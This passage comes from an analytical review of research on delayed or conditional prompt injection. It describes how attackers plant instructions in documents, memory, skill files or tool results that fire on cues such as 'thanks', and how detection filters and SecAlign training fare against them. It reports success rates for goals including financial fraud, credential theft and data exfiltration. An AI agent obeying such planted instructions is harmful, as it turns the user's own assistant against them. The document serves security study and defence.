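For complete instructions in memory, about three-quarters of the attacks that failed in the original session worked in the new one. Since Qwen3.5-Plus stored the content in 85.8% of all cases, the two attempts together succeeded in about 73% of cases, compared with 35.2% in the main results. An audit of only the first session would have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

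One possible reason is that the original session still contained the tool result with the instruction to save a note secretly, which the model might have treated as a sign of an attack. In the new session, only the note remained. But the experiment also retried every failed attack, and some might have worked if repeated in the original session. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Attacks through skill files gained much less from the new session, probably because of their wording. The published template for a complete instruction describes it as an unfinished request from earlier in the session and says to keep it active for the current session. A model that took this literally would have treated the instruction as expired in the new session. An instruction written to last longer might have worked better, so the small gain isn't good evidence that skill files are safer over time.

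The result also varied between models. Qwen3.5-Flash stored the complete instruction in memory in only 43.8% of cases. The new session raised the attack's success rate in those cases from 8.5% to 18.3%. The rate for false facts in its memory rose from 27.6% to 57.1%.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that keep rewriting their own memory. The agent saves text from an attacker's web page during an ordinary task and later treats it as an instruction. In both designs, deleting the page or closing the conversation wouldn't remove the attacker's text, because the agent has its own copy.

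### Twenty turns and four other triggers

In the main tests, the trigger came in the turn right after the planting. Li and colleagues also inserted harmless turns between the two, up to a distance of 20 interactions, but only with false facts and Qwen3.5-Plus.

| Distance from planting to trigger | History | Memory | Skill files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 interaction | 62.7% | 49.3% | 68.5% |
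| 5 interactions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| 12 interactions | 38.0% | 39.7% | 62.2% |
| 20 interactions | 40.7% | 42.7% | 63.1% |

Attacks placed in the conversation history became less effective as the conversation grew, though most of the decline came early. After 20 interactions, a false fact in the history still worked in two out of five cases. Attacks through memory and skill files declined less. Each figure is based on about 150 cases, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

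The test doesn't establish how long a conditional instruction lasts. Like a false fact, an instruction has to be there when the agent looks for it, but the model also has to treat it as still applying. Twenty interactions is also a short test for a saved memory, which might go unused for months.

According to Li and colleagues, a tool call in the later request normally triggered the instructions planted in the history. In a separate test, they wrote versions in which the user's message contained some other cue, with 50 cases of each kind, and kept the user's underlying task and the attacker's aim the same.

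| Cue | Example of what the user mentions | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call | None, the task itself is the cue | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Time | A 5 pm cutoff | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| Emotion | Feeling a bit stressed | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| Place or keyword | The Austin office | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Two cues together | A system refresh and an onboarding checklist | 78.0% | 72.0% |

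The change raised the success rate at least fivefold in every row. A cue in the user's newest message may be easier for a model to recognise than a condition about its own next tool call. The cue might also make the old instruction seem more relevant to that message. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The high rates show that the attack works when the cue is present, but not that the agents waited for the cue. An attacker who wants to target people in one office also needs the attack to stay inactive for everyone else. To test this, Li and colleagues would have had to send the same requests without the deadline or the mention of stress and count how often the agent acted anyway. If it acted just as often, the condition would make no difference. Zou and colleagues did check for early action in their browser experiment and found very little.

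### The place or the wording

The benchmark used a different text for each place. The published template for a direct order refers to stealth in its heading and tells the agent to hide a requirement from the user. The history template is a bland handoff note that presents the instruction as an earlier request from the user. The memory and skill templates present the save as routine maintenance. A model could reject the direct order because it looks suspicious and accept the handoff note because it seems to come from the user, even if the delay had no effect.

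Li and colleagues also put different amounts of preparation into the attacks. They adapted the direct order from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark. For the delayed attacks, they describe having a language model rewrite the templates over several rounds, using failures as feedback, to make them succeed more often. Some of the gap between 8.8% and the delayed rates may come from this tuning.

The agents also had different standing instructions. An agent with memory had to read all its notes at the start of every turn, and an agent with skill files had to read the relevant broad guide before using a tool. The attacker's note was therefore almost certain to enter the agent's context. In a large memory that returns only a few items per request, the same note might never be retrieved, as Chang and colleagues found with plain injected text in document collections.

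All the agents were also instructed to call tools without asking the user for details, except where the test provided a special tool for asking. The model simulating the tools had to return a result however dangerous the action looked, and to report success where it could, whereas a real bank might ask for a password or a confirmation. Li and colleagues accept that their figures measure vulnerability under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often such attacks would succeed in a deployed product. Two simple defences they tried on Qwen3.5-Plus lowered many of the rates but didn't remove the problem.

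In other respects, the benchmark may understate how strong the attacks could be. Li and colleagues didn't adapt the templates to each of the seven models, so GPT-5.4's result of zero for history attacks means that one way of writing the instruction failed 162 times. An attacker targeting a particular product could test other versions on it first.

The trigger experiment shows how much the wording of the cue could change the ranking. In the main results, Qwen3.5-Plus followed 13.0% of planted instructions from the history, 24.7% from skill files and 35.2% from memory. With a time cue, the history rate was 88.0%. Li and colleagues didn't try the new cues with memory or skill files, so it is unknown which of the three would have the highest rate if each had its best available wording.

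## The same goal as a command and as a condition: a paired experiment

Li and colleagues used different texts for their direct and delayed attacks, so their figures can't isolate the effect of the delay. Szczepaniak and colleagues came closer to measuring it in their September 2026 preprint by giving models the same harmful goal in two forms, as an immediate command and as an instruction to wait for a trigger. Averaged over seven models, the commands succeeded in 2.4% of cases and the conditional versions in 16.5%.

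### 896 matched pairs

The experiment used AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated email, banking, Slack and travel accounts. Both injections in each of the 896 pairs had the same goal, such as sending money, and were hidden in the same place, such as an email, a web page or a hotel review. They differed only in phrasing, with one written as a command and the other as a condition.

Every run had two turns. The agent read the hidden text in the first, and in the second the user sent a harmless message containing the trigger. The runs with commands included the same second message, so both versions had two chances to work.

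An attack counted as successful if the agent called a tool that matched the goal and the call ran. For financial fraud, that meant sending money, or scheduling or changing a payment. Promising to do so didn't count. The published rule requires the call to have valid arguments but doesn't mention checking that the money went to the attacker, so in some of the successes it may not have.

### Results by model

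The last two columns show when the conditional versions took effect. A few runs had an effect in both turns.

| Model | Command | Condition | Condition, first turn | Condition, second turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
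| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The difference was statistically significant for every model, including the two Qwen models, where it was 19 successes against none. For Grok-4.20, the 95% interval runs from 31.1% to 37.3%. These intervals treat the pairs as independent, but a generator built the pairs from a limited stock of phrases and payloads. The intervals are therefore weak evidence of how well another attacker's wording would work.

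No model carried out a command in the second turn. A second chance alone therefore doesn't explain why the conditional versions succeeded, and the harmless second message didn't cause the tool calls by itself.

Most of the conditional instructions took effect only after the trigger, as did about 99% of the successful attacks on Grok. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. It often acted as soon as it read the text, and only 45% of the successful attacks on it came purely from the second turn.

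Like Li and colleagues' test of cues, the comparison has no runs in which the second message lacked the trigger, so it can't show whether an agent was waiting for "thanks" or would have acted after any message.

The results suggest that a model's resistance to commands is a poor predictor of its resistance to conditions. Four models never obeyed a command, but their rates for conditions ranged from 2.1% to 34.2%. A test that used only commands would have given Grok-4.20 and Qwen2.5-72B the same perfect score. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the models that best resist commands are the most exposed to conditions, but their results don't support this as a general rule. The Qwen models refused nearly everything in both forms and often called the hidden text phishing.

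### Closing words came first

The three families of trigger had very different success rates.

| Trigger | Grok-4.20 | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closings ("thanks", "bye") | 59.6% | 40.4% | 31.1% | 24.9% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Task verbs | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
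| Meta references | 2.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Closing words were the most successful triggers on every model except Qwen2.5-72B, which had too few successes for the ranking to mean much. On Grok, a closing word worked in about three cases out of five. An average over all triggers therefore understates how often an attacker who chose a good trigger could succeed.

No person was watching the runs, so users' low attention when they sign off can't explain this ranking. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that "thanks" gives the agent nothing else to do, so the planted instruction is the only task left. When asked to summarize emails, the agent has a real task and may stop once it finishes.

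### Which goals succeeded

The experiment used nine kinds of goal, with about 100 pairs each. The table shows how often the conditional versions succeeded on the four models with the largest gaps between commands and conditions.

| Goal | Where the text was hidden | Grok-4.20 | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted bookings | Hotel reviews | 64% | 0% | 8% | 41% |
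| Adding an outsider to Slack | Web page | 47% | 75% | 17% | 15% |
| Mass phishing | Email or calendar event | 37% | 14% | 34% | 9% |
| Financial fraud | Bank transaction | 36% | 42% | 38% | 25% |
| Credential theft | Web page | 34% | 54% | 18% | 2% |
| Email interception | Email or calendar event | 27% | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Unauthorised payment changes | Bank transaction | 24% | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| Data theft | Email or calendar event | 22% | 13% | 15% | 6% |
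| Deleting emails or files | Feedback stored in a drive | 16% | 0% | 21% | 11% |

The purpose of an action seems to matter as well as the tool. Success meant sending an email for both mass phishing and email interception, but Gemini sent one in 34% of the phishing cases and none of the interception cases. The effect of where the instructions were hidden is harder to judge, because both Slack goals came from web pages and both payment goals from bank transactions. A model that did badly on one of these goals may have had trouble with the goal itself, the tools or the source of the text.

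Llama-3.1-8B and its 70-billion-parameter version each carried out conditional instructions for seven of the nine goals, although the preprint describes the threat as broad for the strongest models and narrow for weaker ones. Most of the 8B model's successes were in credential theft and adding outsiders to Slack, where its success rates were 83% and 58%.

### Nine products

Szczepaniak and colleagues then tried the same comparison on nine products in August 2026. They put the hidden text in the README file of a code repository they controlled, asked the agent to download and read the files, and then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if sensitive data they had planted reached their server. They tested each product with 30 conditional instructions and 30 commands.

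| Product | Model | Command | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3% | 83% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash, low setting | 0% | 70% |
| Devin CLI | Cascade SWE 1.6 Slow | 0% | 57% |
| Amazon Kiro CLI | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 57% |
| Cursor CLI | Composer 2.5 Fast | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Code CLI | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
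| Google Assistant | Not stated | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI Codex | GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0% | 43% |

Taken together, that is one success in 270 attempts with commands and about 155 with conditions. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

The individual rates are much less certain. With 30 trials, Codex's 43% has a 95% interval from 27% to 61%, and an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Gemini CLI's interval is about 66% to 93%, so it was probably more vulnerable than Codex in this test. The products between 50% and 57% differ by at most two successes, which is too few to rank them.

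Google Assistant doesn't fit the description of the method, because a README file isn't an obvious way to reach a voice assistant. The outcomes also differed: controlling devices, finding the user's location, deleting calendar events and streaming video. The 50% result is also hard to reconcile with SafeBreach's finding that Gemini refused every plain instruction to open a window when the user said "yes" or "thanks". The preprint doesn't explain the difference. The attacks may have used another product version, another route or better wording, or Google may have changed its defences in the meantime.

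### Why a condition might get through

The preprint offers two reasons. First, the instruction is new text from an outsider when the agent reads the document, but it takes effect one turn later. By then it is part of the conversation history, which the model supposedly trusts, and the newest message really is from the user. Second, a command competes with the user's request, whereas a condition seems to add to it.

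An instruction's place in the history can't be enough to make a model follow it, because the commands were also in the history in the second turn and no model carried them out. The explanation also depends on the condition being unmet until then. By the second turn, a command looks like something the model has already passed over, while a condition has only just come true.

The idea that the instruction adds to the request explains the first turn fairly well. A model can summarize an email without acting on a sentence about "thanks", so it doesn't have to choose between the user and the attacker. The idea explains the second turn less well. If models acted because the payload looked like an extension of what the user wanted, task verbs should have been the best triggers, since they come with a request to extend. But "thanks" worked far better, even though it contains no request.

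In Embrace The Red, Rehberger gives a similar explanation for his memory attack, that Gemini mistook the trigger word for a direct request. But in his attack Gemini had repeated the condition in its own summary, whereas in the paired experiment the condition arrived in a tool's output. An agent that repeated the condition in its first reply might have been more likely to obey later, but the results don't separate those runs from the rest.

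### A model trained to ignore injections

The best evidence that timing matters comes from a test of SecAlign, a method that trains a model to treat instructions in outside content as mere content. In each training example, the model sees one response that follows an injected instruction and one that sticks to the user's task, and the training rewards the second. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained this way, on 2,002 new pairs in AgentDojo.

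| Model | Command | Condition, first turn | Condition, second turn | Condition, either turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| With SecAlign | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The training stopped every command and every conditional instruction that would have taken effect too early, but it removed less than a third of the successes in the second turn. The trained model ignored conditional instructions when it first read them, then obeyed them in 11.8% of cases once the user had supplied the trigger.

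This fits the trusted-history explanation but doesn't prove it. Unless the application rewrites the conversation, the old tool output is still in the context in the second turn, with whatever label it had. SecAlign may have trained the model to handle a suspicious sentence only when it first appears.

Szczepaniak and colleagues partly tested that possibility by training the model further on 1,200 examples of the two-turn attack, rewarding it for not following the planted instruction when the trigger came. They left the triggers "thanks", "bye", "ok" and "sure" out of these examples to see whether the training carried over to new triggers.

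The success rate fell only to 9.6% in the best of three saved versions, after 50 training steps. By 150 steps it had risen to 10.4%. Unfamiliarity with the two-turn pattern therefore doesn't seem to be the whole problem, although a larger or more varied set of examples might have worked better.

The 9.6% comes from a separate run, and its denominator isn't quite comparable with that of the 11.8%. Some requests in these experiments were too long for the model and produced empty responses. The earlier SecAlign run didn't record how often this happened and counted every pair, so any empty responses made the defence look better. In the later run, the undefended model had no such failures. The preprint therefore advises readers to look at the 65% reduction from the undefended rate of 27.5%. Its detector tests exclude the failed requests and start from an undefended rate of 34.3%, so both SecAlign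 figures need adjusting before they can be compared with the detector results.

### How far the results reach

Most of the models that the preprint calls "frontier" were old by August 2026. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, and the tests ran them in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have changed their behaviour. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are from 2025. Grok-4.20 was newer, but the version tested doesn't reason before answering. The product tests used more recent models, mostly small or fast ones. These results don't show how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would respond.

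The size of the gap also depends on how good the commands were. Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that stronger commands, or ones adapted to the target, could narrow the gap. An attacker limited to commands would presumably rewrite a command that never works.

This baseline can vary widely. In the SecAlign experiment, undefended Llama-3.3-70B followed 18.7% of the commands, while Llama-3.1-70B had followed 0.1% in the main experiment. With Llama-3.3, conditions succeeded about one and a half times as often as commands, a much smaller advantage than in the main experiment. Both the model and the test set changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. The larger set's 2,002 pairs also contained only 927 distinct commands.

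Every run lasted two turns, and the trigger came immediately after the instruction was planted. In ordinary use, someone might ask ten more questions before saying "thanks", and the application might shorten or drop the document in the meantime. Li and colleagues tested longer gaps, but only with false facts.

The companies haven't had much opportunity to check the product results. When the preprint appeared, its authors were still notifying them and were withholding the dataset and the details of each attack until they finished. They offer the generator and test records to vetted researchers on request. No independent replication was known by early October 2026, which is unsurprising so soon after publication, so the most striking figures come from one team's work.

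### What was new

The preprint says it introduces the explosive prompt, and contrasts it with Rehberger's delayed tool invocation. According to the preprint, his attack used a single fixed trigger to call a tool, whereas the explosive prompt can attach any payload to an ordinary phrase from the user, using one document and no persistent storage.

Rehberger's published work already had most of these features. In 2024, he wrote in Embrace The Red about instructions that wait for the next request "or trigger keywords", and he called the idea of planting trigger commands "not new". His later memory attack needed only one document and a reply such as "yes". *Invitation Is All You Need*, which preprint co-author Ben Nassi also co-wrote, had already used "thanks" as a trigger.

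Nor does the general technique lack a name, since MITRE lists it as "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions".

Rehberger showed that the attack could work, but his demonstrations were single successful runs, so they couldn't establish whether the same model would have obeyed a plain command, or how often either form would succeed. The preprint adds measurements of both, using matched pairs on seven models, and its turn-by-turn record shows that most of the successes were delayed. Its claim to be the first controlled, paired study of this kind is plausible if "paired" means holding everything but the phrasing constant, which Li and colleagues' comparison didn't do.

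### What developers report about their newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, says that robustness to indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's internal tests. An automated attacker called GPT-Red produced the tests. OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra, so the model may do better on these tests than on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

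The card doesn't divide the 99.79% into immediate and delayed attacks. Its multi-turn tests concern jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful help and adjusts to the model's answers, whereas in a conditional injection the user is the victim and the attacker is absent.

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 for resistance to prompt injection, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Progress has been quick. Around the release of Opus 4.6, VentureBeat described a weakness, disclosed in Anthropic's system card, that persistent attackers could exploit more than half the time.

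None of these figures is a separate rate for delayed injections. The tests may include such attacks, since an automated attacker could well discover conditional wording, but a low overall failure rate could still hide a weakness to them. If one in every hundred of OpenAI's test attacks were delayed and a fifth of those succeeded, they would account for 0.2 percentage points of the failure rate, nearly all of the 0.21% that OpenAI reports.

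## Detecting the condition when the content is read

A model trained with SecAlign ignored planted conditional instructions when it first read them, but still followed some of them a turn later. A filter can check each email, web page or tool result before the model reads it. Delaying the trigger doesn't help the attacker here, because the whole instruction is already in the text. But the instruction is hard to detect, since a sentence about what to do when somebody says "thanks" looks a lot like ordinary writing.

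A filter gives each text a score, and the application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Recall is the share of malicious texts that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Classifiers, a probe and a sliding window

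Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three existing filters and one of their own. Two of the existing filters, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, are small language models that label a text as harmless or malicious.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 filter labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, according to its documentation, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. The first version also had an "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found this too broad to be useful and dropped it. The "thanks" example doesn't override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 could miss it and still be working as intended.

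In *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix a different weakness. Earlier classifiers often flagged harmless sentences just because they contained a word such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes the remedy, using the filter's earlier name. Li and Liu fed every token in the vocabulary to a trained classifier, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences with those tokens and added the sentences to the training data.

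*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's internal activity instead of classifying the text directly. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a vector for every token, and the last token's vector draws on everything before it. Using that vector, a linear classifier was trained to separate 10,000 clean texts from 10,000 with an inserted instruction. PIShield therefore checks for an instruction, whether or not the wording is hostile. The model it reads can be a small open one, separate from the model that runs the agent.

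DeFuse, the filter that Szczepaniak and colleagues built, is much simpler. It cuts a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, each starting five words after the last. FastText, an older method for representing words as vectors, encodes each window, and a linear classifier scores it. The document gets the score of its highest-scoring window, so the harmless text in a long email doesn't dilute the score of one malicious sentence. That window also shows roughly where the sentence is.

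DeFuse's training set had 7,844 samples, half of them real emails from Enron and half conditional injections from the researchers' own generator. On a laptop, DeFuse took about 1 millisecond per short document, compared with 31 for Prompt Guard 2, 43 for PIGuard and 139 for PIShield.

### The released filters

For the first test, Szczepaniak and colleagues inserted injections into the middle of emails, Wikipedia articles, web pages and texts from chatbot training sets. An earlier version had used the injected sentences alone, so a classifier could score almost perfectly using only their short length. The final test had 3,998 harmless documents and 1,870 with conditional injections.

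The second test used tool results that an agent running Llama-3.3-70B had received in AgentDojo. The researchers counted a successful attack as blocked if the filter would have flagged any of the tool results in that run. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% in both tests, but PIShield's actual rate on tool results was 0.45%.

| Filter as released | Conditional injections caught in documents | Attacks still succeeding on agent traffic |
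| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 did best on documents, but only with a lower threshold than its standard one. At the standard threshold, it caught 16.5% of the conditional injections. It tended to give them higher scores than harmless documents, but most of those scores were still too low to count as malicious. Setting the threshold low enough to catch every injection would mean flagging 46.0% of harmless documents with Prompt Guard 2, 91.6% with PIGuard and 97.1% with PIShield.

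PIShield ranked last on documents but first on agent traffic. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to the change from short documents to structured tool results, but results in their appendix point to a more specific reason. At its standard threshold, PIShield flagged 97.6% of the harmless documents from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chatbots, and none from Wikipedia. It was detecting instructions, as its designers intended, but four of the eight sources of harmless documents were chatbot training sets. Keeping false alarms on documents to 1% therefore required a threshold so high that most attacks passed too. Tool results such as bank transactions presumably contain fewer instructions, so a lower threshold was enough.

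Szczepaniak and colleagues report inconsistent recall figures for malicious tool results. In one passage, they write that the released filters caught at most 18.8% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, but their detailed results list 17.6% for Prompt Guard 2, 1.2% for PIGuard and 56.6% for PIShield. The detailed figures are more plausible, because a filter that caught less than a fifth of the malicious results is unlikely to have cut successful attacks from 34.3% to 9.7%.

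They also claim that conditional wording gets past defences more easily than a command at every layer they measured. Their own results show a clear advantage against the models but none against the filters. At the standard threshold, the released PIGuard caught 47.1% of the conditional injections in documents and only 24.0% of the commands. PIShield caught 77.9% of each. Prompt Guard 2 caught 16.5% of the conditional injections but 13.6% of conditional injections and commands together, so it too seems to have caught a smaller share of the commands.

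### What retraining changed

Szczepaniak and colleagues then retrained the filters on examples from their generator without changing the filters' designs. The first column of results again uses a 1% false-positive rate.

| Filter after retraining | Caught in documents | False-positive rate on agent traffic | Attacks still succeeding on agent traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 87.8% | 1% target | 7.5% |
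| PIGuard | 89.5% | 1% target | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 99.2% | 1% target | 29.2% |
| DeFuse, strict threshold | 99.6% | 0.10% | 25.8% |
| DeFuse, looser threshold | 99.6% | 5% target | 3.0% |

The improvement in the two classifiers is good evidence that their problem was a lack of training data. PIShield's 29.2% is weak evidence about its design, because the retrained version was trained on texts cut off at 256 tokens and then tested on tool results of up to 4,096 tokens. The released version's 9.7% is more trustworthy.

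The two DeFuse rows show the same filter with different thresholds. On agent traffic, 4.5% of harmless tool results scored 0.9999 or higher, practically the maximum. No usable threshold gave a false-positive rate close to 1%, so the procedure fell back on one that flagged 0.10% of harmless results and let most attacks through. When false positives were allowed up to 5%, only 3.0% of attacks succeeded.

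The abstract presents this 3.0% alongside the classifiers' 7.5% and 8.1%, although the classifiers had a budget of 1% rather than 5%. DeFuse is faster, but Szczepaniak and colleagues don't report how the classifiers would do at 5%, so DeFuse may or may not be the better filter.

Retraining also made both classifiers flag many harmless Wikipedia articles. At the standard threshold, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of them and PIGuard 39%, though neither had flagged any before. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 3% of harmless text from any other source. An earlier saved version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless Wikipedia articles, but it detected only 33% of the conditional injections hidden in Wikipedia articles. Anyone choosing the version with the best overall score would have chosen the one that flagged 47%. Retrained PIShield, which had only 4,097 adjustable parameters, flagged 0.3% of the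 harmless articles.

On agent traffic, 12.9% of imperative injections still succeeded against the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% against the retrained PIGuard, whereas SecAlign had stopped them all. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore recommend using a filter and a trained model together. That seems sensible, but they didn't test the combination.

All these gains were measured on attacks from the same generator as the training examples. The researchers removed test payloads that also appeared in the training data, but the sentence templates, condition words and triggers came from the same lists in both sets.

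### Why long documents cause false alarms

DeFuse flags a document if any one of its windows scores above the threshold. Suppose a harmless window has a probability *p* of doing so, and the document has *N* windows. If the windows are independent, the chance that none of them causes a false alarm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The document's false-positive rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

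A document of 2,000 words with an injection added has 402 windows. If *p* is 1%, the filter would flag about 98% of harmless documents of that length (1 − 0.99<sup>402</sup>).

The formula can also be turned round to find the rate each window needs. For a document-level rate of 5%,

p = 1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>1/402</sup> ≈ 0.000128

This is 0.0128%, or about one false alarm in 7,800 windows. For a document with 22 windows (100 words plus an injection), the rate could be as high as 0.23%, about 18 times as much.

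Neighbouring windows share ten words, so they aren't independent, but the formula still fits the measurements well. At DeFuse's standard threshold, Szczepaniak and colleagues found false alarms in 30.6% of harmless 100-word documents, which have 18 windows each. That implies a false alarm rate of about 2% per window. At that rate, the formula predicts false alarms in 86% of harmless 500-word documents, which have 98 windows each, and the measured figure was 85.6%. At 2,000 words, DeFuse flagged every harmless document.

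A fixed threshold therefore can't work for documents of very different lengths. When the researchers set the threshold to give about 5% false alarms on Enron emails, DeFuse flagged 46.0% of full Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. They attribute this to length alone, but subject or style seems to matter too. Web pages from the C4 collection had almost the same median length as the emails, but DeFuse flagged 17.7% of the pages and 5.8% of the emails. Even with every text cut to 100 words, it flagged Wikipedia articles more than twice as often as Enron emails.

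Choosing a separate threshold for each document length would help a lot. In the 2,000-word test, a suitable threshold caught 96.8% of the injections with no false alarms among 500 harmless documents. But a very strict threshold only works if harmless text rarely scores as high as injections do. On agent traffic, DeFuse gave near-maximum scores to 4.5% of harmless tool results, so raising the threshold would have removed few false alarms before it missed many attacks.

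The same arithmetic applies to the other filters when they have to split a text. Prompt Guard 2 can read 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one. A 2,000-word document would need about six segments. With a 1% false-positive rate per segment, the document's rate would be about 6%, which is far better than 98% but six times the intended rate.

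The chance of a false alarm also grows with each tool result an agent reads. If the false alarm rate is 1% per harmless result, an agent that reads ten of them has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. At a rate of 5%, the chance is about 40%. Szczepaniak and colleagues worked from a log of completed runs, so they could tell which attacks a filter would have blocked but not how many ordinary tasks it would have disrupted.

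### Other filters and written conditions

Few other published tests of filters include conditional wording. The clearest is in *PIShield*, where Zou and colleagues compared nine filters on Musique and NarrativeQA, two collections of questions about long texts. They inserted a sentence three times at random places in each text. The sentence told the model to give a specific wrong answer when the user asked a specific question. Each table cell gives the result for Musique, then NarrativeQA.

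| Filter | Planted conditions missed | Harmless texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIShield | 0%, 2% | 2%, 0% |
| PromptArmor | 46%, 57% | 1%, 3% |
| TaskTracker | 22%, 34% | 86%, 71% |
| ProtectAI | 89%, 69% | 13%, 22% |
| InjecGuard | 91%, 65% | 13%, 33% |
| PIGuard | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 0%, 0% | 35%, 33% |
| DataSentinel | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| AttentionTracker | 0%, 0% | 99%, 98% |

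The three filters at the bottom found every planted condition, but two flagged nearly everything. Text length may be part of the reason, since DataSentinel had flagged at most 1% of the harmless texts in four collections of shorter texts. PIGuard flagged nothing.

Only PIShield did well on both measures, but the test data made detection easier. The planted sentence followed a single template and appeared three times, and the harmless texts were mostly question-answering passages with few instructions that could cause false alarms. The test also didn't check whether a model would wait for a later turn, because the condition was that the user asked a particular question and the filters only had to recognise the planted sentence.

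Filters that recognise instructions do well when harmless texts contain none and badly when they contain many, so PIShield's excellent result here is consistent with its 13.4% in the documents of Szczepaniak and colleagues.

### False alarms for each real attack

How many false alarms accompany each real find depends mostly on how rare attacks are. If a share *b* of the texts are malicious, the number is

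false alarms per find = (false-positive rate × (1 − b)) / (recall × b)

On the web, *b* is tiny, as Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on only about one page in 124,000. Even a filter that caught every injection would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every real injection if its false-positive rate were 1%, and about 6,200 if it were 5%. Pages with conditional phrasing were rarer still, at most about one in 1.2 million.

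The next table applies the formula to conditional injections. It includes two higher assumptions about how common they are, because they could make up a far larger share of an agent's inbox or a set of job applications than of the web. The last row uses DeFuse's results on wording it had not seen in training (88.0% recall and 4.7% false positives).

| Filter | One text in 1.2 million | One in 10,000 | One in 100 |
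| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2, as released | 23,000 | 190 | 1.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2, retrained | 14,000 | 110 | 1.1 |
| DeFuse, unseen wording | 64,000 | 530 | 5.3 |

These figures are rough because the web count missed injections in unfamiliar wording, and the filters' rates come from artificial documents that may not resemble real pages. The false-positive rate would probably be higher on long pages. The estimate for the web is also generous because it counts every conditional phrase as a correct detection, although most of those on live pages were copyright notices addressed to AI systems.

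According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google's scan drew on an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 20 to 30 million of those pages by mistake. The rate that Khodayari and colleagues found implies that only about 16,000 to 24,000 contain injections.

False alarms also aren't spread evenly. Google describes an overwhelming number in its early experiments, many of them in writing about prompt injection. An assistant for a security team would therefore encounter far more false alarms than one that books restaurants.

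A filter with a high ratio can still be useful. If a false alarm only removes one of 20 search results, the user may not notice. But if it blocks the email the user asked about, the assistant has failed at its task, and a user who sees this often enough will probably want to turn the filter off.

### Harmless instructions with the same form

Many ordinary documents tell the reader what to do when something happens. A company policy might say to forward a complaint to the legal department when a customer mentions a lawsuit. Instruction files for coding agents often consist largely of such rules, for example to run the tests whenever the user asks for a release. Suppose a support manual contains this sentence:

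> When a customer asks for a refund, send the order details to the billing address below.

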